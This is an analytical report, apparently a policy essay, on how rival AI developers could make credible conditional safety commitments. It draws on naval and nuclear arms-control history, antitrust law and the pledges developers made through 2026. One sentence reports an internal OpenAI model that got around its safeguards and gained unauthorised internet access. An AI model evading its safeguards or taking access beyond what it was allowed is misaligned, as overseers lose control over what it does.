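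The nuclear test ban treaty has never taken effect, yet countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. Most nuclear-armed countries follow the ban, and each can see that the others do too. WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world.

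In October 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secretly testing nuclear weapons, which they deny, and said the United States would test "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Each says it is responding to the other, but they disagree about whether anyone has already started testing. If both act on their stated conditions, a mistaken accusation could end a moratorium that has lasted more than 30 years.

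### When one outsider cancels the rules of war

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare applied only if every country in a war was a party to it. If one small country that had not ratified it joined the war, the convention no longer bound the others, even in their dealings with each other. This happened in the First World War because Serbia and the Ottoman Empire, among others, had not ratified it.

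The clause protected a country from having to obey rules that an enemy could ignore, but it also cancelled duties between enemies that had both accepted them. Governments often treated the rules as binding custom anyway, and the Nuremberg tribunal later held that by 1939 they bound everyone. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dropped the idea, so parties stay bound towards each other even if another country in the war is not a party. An AI agreement that released developers only from its more expensive duties would work similarly.

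Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others attached reservations to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. They said they would not be bound towards countries outside the protocol, or towards an enemy if it or its allies broke the ban. For these countries, the reservations turned the protocol into a promise not to use these weapons first.

Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason, though commanders also doubted that gas would help them much. The 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical weapons failed where the victim could not reply in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used chemical weapons in China. The threat to drop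 restraint is credible when the victim has the weapon ready and can use it within days, so it is weaker coming from an AI developer that would need months to train an unsafe model.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, along with a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two governments withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections.

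Both had strong reasons to act anyway. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, which left many of these weapons with little military use, and an attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet ones. The arrangement was quick because neither side had to settle definitions or penalties first. The lack of inspections mattered later, when the United States complained that Russia had not fully kept its commitments and could not prove how many warheads remained.

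Bush gave up weapons he could spare, so his example is a precedent for an AI developer that first adopts a practice requiring little sacrifice and then asks rivals to match it. It is a poor precedent for a practice that requires a large sacrifice, such as refusing a more efficient architecture.

### The cases compared

The fourth column gives the time a party would need to gain an advantage by breaking or leaving the arrangement. These times are rough.

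| Case | Parties | How visible a breach was | Time to gain an advantage | Release terms | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 naval limits | 3 | Ships visible, exact weight less so | Years for new ships | Notice, then proportionate increases by the others | Until the end of 1936 |
| 1936 naval treaty | 3 main powers at first, later more | Same | About 4 years for a battleship | Notice, consultation and a three-month wait | 1937 to 1939 |
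| 1958 test moratorium | 3 | Large tests visible, small underground ones less so | Weeks, if prepared in secret | Each government's own statements | Almost 3 years |
| Soviet test moratorium | 1 | Same | Weeks | Ended after the first US test of 1987 | Almost 19 months |
| US law of 1992 | 1 | Good seismic detection | Months to years | Ban ends if another country tests | No US test since |
| Test ban treaty | 179, not yet in force | Global monitoring network | Months to years | Six months' notice, once in force | Waiting since 1996 |
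| Hague Convention, 1907 | Dozens | Enemies usually knew | Immediate | Void if any country in the war was not a party | Custom and the 1949 conventions removed the condition |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Over 140 | Enemies usually knew | Immediate, from existing stocks | Under reservations, void towards an enemy whose side broke it | In force since 1928 |
| 1991 withdrawals | 2 | Announcements public, stocks uninspected | Weeks to months | None | Mostly kept, Russian compliance disputed |

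The release terms did not reliably predict what governments did. The United States kept its moratorium in November 1958 and again in 1998, though its conditions for resuming had been met both times. In 1938 it left the tonnage limit without proof that the condition for leaving had been met. Whether governments stayed or left depended on how much they stood to gain by building or testing. The terms did affect how quickly they left. The three-month wait in 1938 gave Britain time to negotiate a new limit, while in 1961 the Soviet Union went from announcement to explosion in about two days.

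Governments rarely sign arms control agreements when restraint would require a large sacrifice and breaches would be hard to detect. Few cases in the table therefore show what happens under those conditions, and most of the table's cases are easier than the one AI developers face.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Battleships and large nuclear tests are easier to detect than a change to the code that computes a model's rewards, because a battleship occupies a shipyard for years and a large test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Even so, navies could miss important details about rival ships. Western navies knew in 1938 that Japan was building large ships, but not how large. NavWeaps notes that American naval intelligence still listed the *Yamato* class at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns in October 1942. Japan had labelled the guns "special type 40 cm" to hide their true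 size. Experts correctly estimated 18-inch guns and at least 60,000 tons from a photograph in February 1944, then argued that such a ship would be impractical. Germany also cheated, giving the weight of the *Bismarck* as 35,000 tons when it was more than 41,000.

A promise about training practices is more like the naval limits on tonnage and gun size than a ban on building ships. Rivals can see that a developer has released a model, as they could see a ship's hull, but the rule covers something they can't see from outside. The naval precedent therefore gives little reason to trust outside observation and supports putting assessors inside the company.

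The difference in speed is more serious. A battleship took about four years to build, so the three-month wait was only about 6% of that time. If a developer trained a model in four months, 6% would be about a week. A three-month wait would use up two thirds of the 4.4 months calculated earlier as the longest tolerable detection lag. The 1936 treaty also required a country to give the others a ship's planned size and guns at least four months before laying the keel. Developers could similarly give an assessor their reward code before each large training run, with a much shorter wait.

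Companies also face risks that countries did not. A company that adopts a costly safety practice may lose customers or be sued by its shareholders, whereas a government that accepted smaller guns faced neither risk. Governments could agree with their rivals on what each would build, but companies that did so might break competition law. In other ways companies are easier to bind. A government can order a company to adopt a training practice, and a court can enforce a contract between two companies, whereas nobody could order Japan to accept the 14-inch limit on guns.

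Recent work on AI agreements draws more on arms control verification methods than on release clauses. Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements was. This would require preparation, including ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand once they had the political will. His conclusion therefore applies more to limits on large training runs than to rules about rewards.

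AI agreements also differ from naval ones because growing computing power can shorten the time available to respond to a breach, as in Gan's analysis of a pause. The *Yamato* would have taken about as long to build in 1942 as in 1937, so a notice period that was long enough at the start would have stayed long enough. An AI agreement would have to shorten its notice periods and inspection intervals as training became faster, rather than set them once for six years as the naval powers did.

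## Whether rivals may lawfully bind one another

Rival companies that agree on how to build their products may break competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law. The terms that make a conditional commitment believable also make an antitrust case easier to prove. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI safety and antitrust, points out that a firm commitment, a duty to notify, inspections and penalties all help a plaintiff show that competitors had an agreement and what it required. A plaintiff challenging the specimen commitment could quote its participation threshold and start date as evidence.

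### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the act only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

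Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering their reasons. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A promise by rivals to stop developing or releasing models could easily count as an output restriction. The Supreme Court has made exceptions, as in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because sports teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. It judged the college league's limits on televised football under the rule of reason instead, but the league still lost.

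Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

That ruling is awkward for AI developers because the engineers' argument was much like the usual case for a conditional commitment, which is that competition pushes companies to neglect safety. Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition. Buyers can't see how a company trained its model, so a shared standard with outside checks could help them choose safer models and reward the companies that make them. Felstead thinks a court might also be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly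 harm people who aren't the developers' customers, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing that argument.

Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that European Union law requires only evidence of concerted practices or exchanges of information, not proof of a formal agreement. But companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

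### Four ways to organise a pause

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, shows how much the legal risk depends on design. Under their scheme, developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models once they are told. Work resumes after someone has investigated the danger and the safeguards meet agreed thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a longer paper by Felstead, assesses four versions:

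| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to | None from obeying it |
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Common auditor | Each has its own contract with the same auditor | Medium |
| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with one another | High |

The common auditor reduces the risk because the developers make no direct promises to each other, and the auditor applies an objective test. But each contract still obliges a developer to pause when a rival's model fails, so one company's failure restricts another's output. Separate contracts may not protect the developers either. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted the same terms from a cinema chain, knowing that the chain had asked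 the others too.

A public conditional pledge falls between voluntary pausing and a pausing agreement. If a company says it will adopt a practice once its rivals do, and they reply that they will, the exchange looks like an offer and an acceptance. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, for telling investors on a public call that it would raise prices if its only rival cooperated. Prices are a more obvious antitrust target than safety, but the case shows that announcing a condition in public doesn't make it lawful. The earlier remedy for circular promises, in which each company says it will count a rival's equivalent pledge as assurance, also makes an agreement easier to prove.

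### Where a shared training practice falls

Keeping graders from reading the chain of thought is closer to a technical safety standard than to a limit on output, because developers could still train as many models as they liked and release them whenever they chose. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason, but they also look at how the companies set them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting with their own recruits to keep plastic pipe out of a safety code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

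The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The specimen commitment falls between the two, because it controls how each company trains its models but mostly leaves the timetable to the company.

A larger capability penalty would increase the risk. If an agreement to avoid looped architectures made models much more expensive, customers could argue that the developers had conspired to keep a cheaper product off the market. Such an agreement would look more like the carmakers' than the washing machine makers'.

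Terms that delay releases carry even more legal risk. The specimen's rule on accidental exposure can delay a model's release, and the proposed hold on suspect models during an inquiry restricts output even more directly. Signatories could drop both terms and let each company set its own release dates, but a company that cheated could then profit from its model during the inquiry.

The parties would also have to limit what they learned about each other. Figures on computing power or unreleased models could help rivals coordinate prices and release dates. An independent body could collect these figures and tell the signatories only whether enough developers had joined. The signatories could also face a claim that they had organised a boycott if they persuaded cloud companies to refuse to serve developers that had not signed.

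### Whether developers need an exemption

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks rivals need an antitrust exemption for at least some kinds of cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes his September request for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company could act on safety without waiting for an exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need one.

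Current and former officials are mostly sceptical that developers need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also suggested that existing law was adequate and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

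Part of this disagreement is about what the companies want to do. Kanter and Lehane were talking about working together on safety, while Amodei also wants to limit the pace of development. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing when to release a model.

*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) published antitrust experts' answers to the same question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. Guidance might be enough for the specimen's rule about graders, particularly if developers removed the terms that could delay releases. A joint pause, or a ban on a much more efficient architecture, would probably require Congress to act.

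### Protection under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time can avoid triple damages. Developers could probably use the act to design and run monitorability tests together. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, so it may not cover an agreement to pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* suggests amending the act to cover safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

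The sample commitment is harder to classify because it controls how developers make their products rather than whether they sell them. Asking a standards body to write the rule would only partly help, because the act protects the body but not the companies that take part.

The Justice Department and the FTC could say more clearly what they would allow. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market and for joint research that had at least three independent rivals. An agreement among most frontier developers would have been too large for either.

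In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. ITIF, a technology think tank, asks them in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to presume that companies may exchange information if it is old, aggregated and not strategic. That presumption wouldn't help much with checking whether a particular developer is keeping its promise now. The agencies don't appear to have issued new guidelines as of early December.

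Woodward also said in September that the government was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. No company had asked to meet him at the time. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

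Rather than wait for general guidance, developers could send the Justice Department a draft agreement and ask whether it would sue, a procedure called a business review. The department may decline to answer or change its mind later, and its answer wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing. But the specimen agreement is precise enough to submit, and a favourable answer might influence a court.

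### A new exemption or a law for everyone

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a place for an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But an exemption for sharing information would not cover a promise to train models in a particular way.

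The bill has stalled in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a vote to begin debate failed in July. In early December Congress was still negotiating the final version, and it was unclear whether the exemption would survive. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, a possible model for an AI exemption, was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it.

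The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets him approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, so he seems unlikely to use the Act for one.

A law that required every developer to follow the practice would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind American developers that hadn't signed a commitment, so no developer would have to wait for enough rivals to sign. Foreign developers could still gain an advantage, but Congress could make the duty conditional on other countries adopting it, much as it made its 1992 nuclear test ban conditional. Rivals may also lobby together for a rule that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.

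Congress isn't close to passing a law of this kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. The bill's Republican co-author hasn't accepted the changes, though Democrats will control both chambers from January. These measures would give outsiders more information but wouldn't require any particular training practice.

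### Who could sue, and for what

The Justice Department could challenge an agreement in a civil or criminal case, and the FTC and state attorneys general could bring civil cases. Private plaintiffs, such as customers, can sue for three times their losses. If customers proved that an unlawful agreement among four developers had cost them $100 million, they could recover $300 million, and could collect all of it from one developer.

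Even an investigation that leads to no legal action may discourage companies from signing. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had accepted stricter emission limits in talks with California, and dropped the case five months later.

Signatories might also want to sue each other for breach. If the agreement is lawful, their promises can form an ordinary contract. If it breaks antitrust law, a court won't enforce it, so a developer that cheated could escape liability by arguing that the agreement was illegal. It might use the same argument to recover a forfeited deposit.

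US courts also generally refuse to enforce a penalty fixed in advance unless it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. In the earlier two-developer example, the victim of a four-month breach loses 12 units, but a deposit has to be 32 units to deter cheating if the chance of discovery is 25%. A judge might well reject a deposit so much larger than the loss.

Shareholders could object that a costly practice reduces profits. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith. Directors could defend the practice as a way to avoid accidents and lawsuits, but would have much less protection if they knowingly approved an illegal agreement. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. This duty makes a safety practice easier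 to justify, but the public can't use it to make either company keep a pledge.

A public pledge alone usually creates no contract, because nobody has given the company anything in return. The FTC can treat a false or broken promise to customers as deceptive, and investors can sue over statements that misled them about something important. Both kinds of claim are easier to bring over a specific promise, such as "no grader reads the chain of thought", than over a promise to develop AI responsibly. A company can withdraw a pledge openly before breaking it, which makes it hard for anyone to show they were deceived.

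### Protecting companies that are already ahead

Leading developers could use a safety agreement to keep smaller ones out. If inspections cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on inspections, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. The leaders could also choose a practice that suits their own methods, as the steel pipe makers tried to do.

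FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to rules written by a "small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

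Gomez's company competes with the leaders, so it has its own reasons to object, but the concern is sound. An agreement among all the leading developers would protect the public best and also give its members the most power over everyone else. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that competing developers can work together in ways that benefit consumers if they have proper antitrust procedures, but warns against using a good purpose to justify practices that harm them.

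Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible, keep making their own business decisions and check whether the arrangement excludes anyone. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption that would cover sharing information and assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. It also proposes letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

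The specimen agreement's capability standard already exempts most small developers, and larger signatories could also pay more of the inspection costs. A public agency could address Gomez's objection about who writes the rules by publishing the draft and letting smaller developers and customers comment before anyone signs.

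## What developers have pledged to do if rivals do the same

Since at least 2018, AI developers have made promises that depend on what their rivals do, though none is as precise as the specimen commitment. In its charter of that year, OpenAI pledged that if another project with compatible values and a concern for safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify, and it has never announced that one did.

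In an open letter in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". The call went unanswered, and it included no way for labs to promise that they would stop if the others did. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

### Backing a pause that everyone joins

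In January 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at Davos (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). She asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so", he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as this moment approached.

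This opinion about a hypothetical case didn't commit Google to anything. Hassabis also had little reason to expect the condition to be met. A year earlier he had told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do". Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that at the same Davos meeting he said slowing down "would require some coordination". Amodei said there that his side couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

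In July, Hassabis made a more specific proposal, reported in Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. A US standards body would receive new models 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the frontier developers could coordinate a slowdown. A pause would then depend on evidence examined by someone other than the developers.

Anthropic had made its own conditional statement on 4 June in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI systems that help create their successors. The company said it "would expect to" slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "verifiably" did so. That wording is weaker than "will", and the condition was almost impossible to meet at the time because outside assessors didn't yet have the access they needed to verify a slowdown.

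Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days before its call for a pause. A company preparing a share sale benefits from looking responsible, and a promise that depends on its rivals lets it look responsible without giving up any revenue. The timing suggests this motive but doesn't show whether Anthropic meant what it wrote.

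### The employees' letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government for help but did not promise, even conditionally, to slow down, so signing required almost nothing of their companies.

Their request was also modest. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a reader who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to a headline from the technology news site The Information that The AI Daily Brief lists.

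Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that developers might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

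On 19 August 2026, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that developers had no formal agreements to pause or slow down. Several were holding back at the time, but each for its own reasons.

### An offer without a condition

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. The more demanding steps depended on other companies and on governments.

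Altman and Musk backed the plan almost immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In that statement he supported the plan but did not promise to let evaluators into Google DeepMind.

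OpenAI took longer to act on its promise than to make it. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* could say only that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Apollo's short pilot at OpenAI is narrower than METR's ongoing access at Anthropic, but Altman hadn't said what would count as a match, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept its promise.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The step has had some costs all the same, such as office space, staff time and a risk of leaks. The companies' talk of slowing down may also have cost them some goodwill. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that it unsettled some of the young companies that build on their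 models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

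All six companies signed together, so none had to go first. Because a company can ignore the accord without legal consequences, it has little need for a release clause.

Amodei thinks the accord calls for steps similar to those he proposed on evaluators. If he is right, the accord is the closest that Google, Meta and xAI have come to matching Anthropic. But an external auditor may see much less than an evaluator working inside the company, and as of early December none of the three appears to have promised employee-like access. Google and Meta also did not join the Paris Call in November.

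### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic's delay of its next model from November to January is the biggest sacrifice in this record that a company has made without an incident forcing it to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, models gain about 1.6 points in six weeks. Anthropic will probably lose less than that, since it is continuing smaller experiments that will make up some of the time.

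The delay covers only pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and other safety work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic also trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. According to The Straits Times, the company has postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei says he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

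Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes the company did postpone something.

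Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the day of the essay, which Tech Trenches takes as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost. This is weak evidence, because investors had known about the delay for a month and index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and lets an agency extend the period.

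A waiting period sets a developer's research back by much less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, then in 14 days with the old model they do what would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose just over two days. In a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days in the shorter wait and 30 to 45 days in the longer one. Anthropic has therefore committed to the shorter wait alone and asked for the longer one to apply to everyone.

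Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later that day. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

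OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for other developers, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, traces the pause to an internal OpenAI model that got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

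OpenAI could have answered Anthropic by offering its own 14-day wait, and Anthropic could have answered OpenAI by publishing its perplexity figures. Neither appears to have done so by early December, but they had only a few days to respond. Antitrust concerns may also have held them back.

### The charge of costless pledging

In June, Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A simple calculation supports this if the condition is that every rival must agree. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of agreeing to slow down. The chance that all four agree is only 24%, but the chance that at least three agree is 65%, so the company is much more likely to have to keep its promise if it requires agreement from at least three rivals instead of all four.

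The charge fits Hassabis's answer well, since he was asked about every big AI company in the world. It fits Anthropic's less well, because the company has spoken of needing "multiple" labs in several countries, which could mean fewer than all of them. But Anthropic has never said how many, so it can always reply that too few have joined.

The best reply to the charge is Schulman's point about common knowledge. If developers keep racing only because each doubts the others, a developer can use a conditional pledge to show a rival that it would welcome restraint.

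A rival learns less from a conditional pledge the more likely insincere developers are to make it too. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A would keep to a mutual slowdown. If 90% of developers that would keep to one make the pledge, and so do 70% of those that wouldn't, hearing it from A raises B's estimate only to 46%. If A instead takes a step that 30% of sincere developers would take but only 5% of insincere ones, B's estimate rises to 80%. In the assurance game at the start, B needed to be more than 50% sure before adopting a practice, so only the step would persuade it.

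A pledge can also show where agreement is possible if it specifies how many developers must take part. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would each slow down if three of the five leading US developers did, Google would do so only if all five did, and Meta and xAI would refuse regardless. Nobody would slow down, but if all five published their conditions, everyone could see that an agreement could begin if Google lowered its number to three. None of the actual pledges is specific enough to show this.

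Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the moral objection that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He criticises Amodei for wanting a wait of 60 to 90 days but not adopting it without assurance that competitors will too. He calculates that even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay that loss by only 84 days, assuming research stops completely during each wait. If research continues and new models make it 20% faster, the total delay would be about two weeks.

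Häggström's view is one side of a debate over whether the leading companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was among those who replied in its favour. The dispute is partly about how rivals and governments would respond. A company that stopped would give up its influence over rivals if they carried on at full speed, and might delay the danger very little. But it could achieve more than any pledge if its departure shocked governments into acting.

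Amodei has left his position on a joint pause unclear. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would no longer apply if those states stopped too. thezvi therefore wants him to answer Alexander's question of whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, Anthropic's June statement can't cover such a pause, and rivals should know this before they try to meet its condition.

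Lobbying is another way to judge companies' sincerity, because a law could require every developer to do what companies say they won't do alone. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei proposed much stronger measures in November but named no bill or sponsor. If Anthropic now promotes a binding waiting period in Congress as actively as it promoted that draft, it will be harder to argue that its pledges require no sacrifice.

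### What pledges and first moves have produced

The table covers the main promises since 2018. Its last column is based on public statements up to early December 2026.

| Promise | Condition | Who could check | Cost so far | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | None | None |
| Hassabis's answer, January | All big AI companies would pause | No agreed body | None | None known |
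| Anthropic's statement, June | Others near the frontier verifiably slow down | No agreed body | None | None known |
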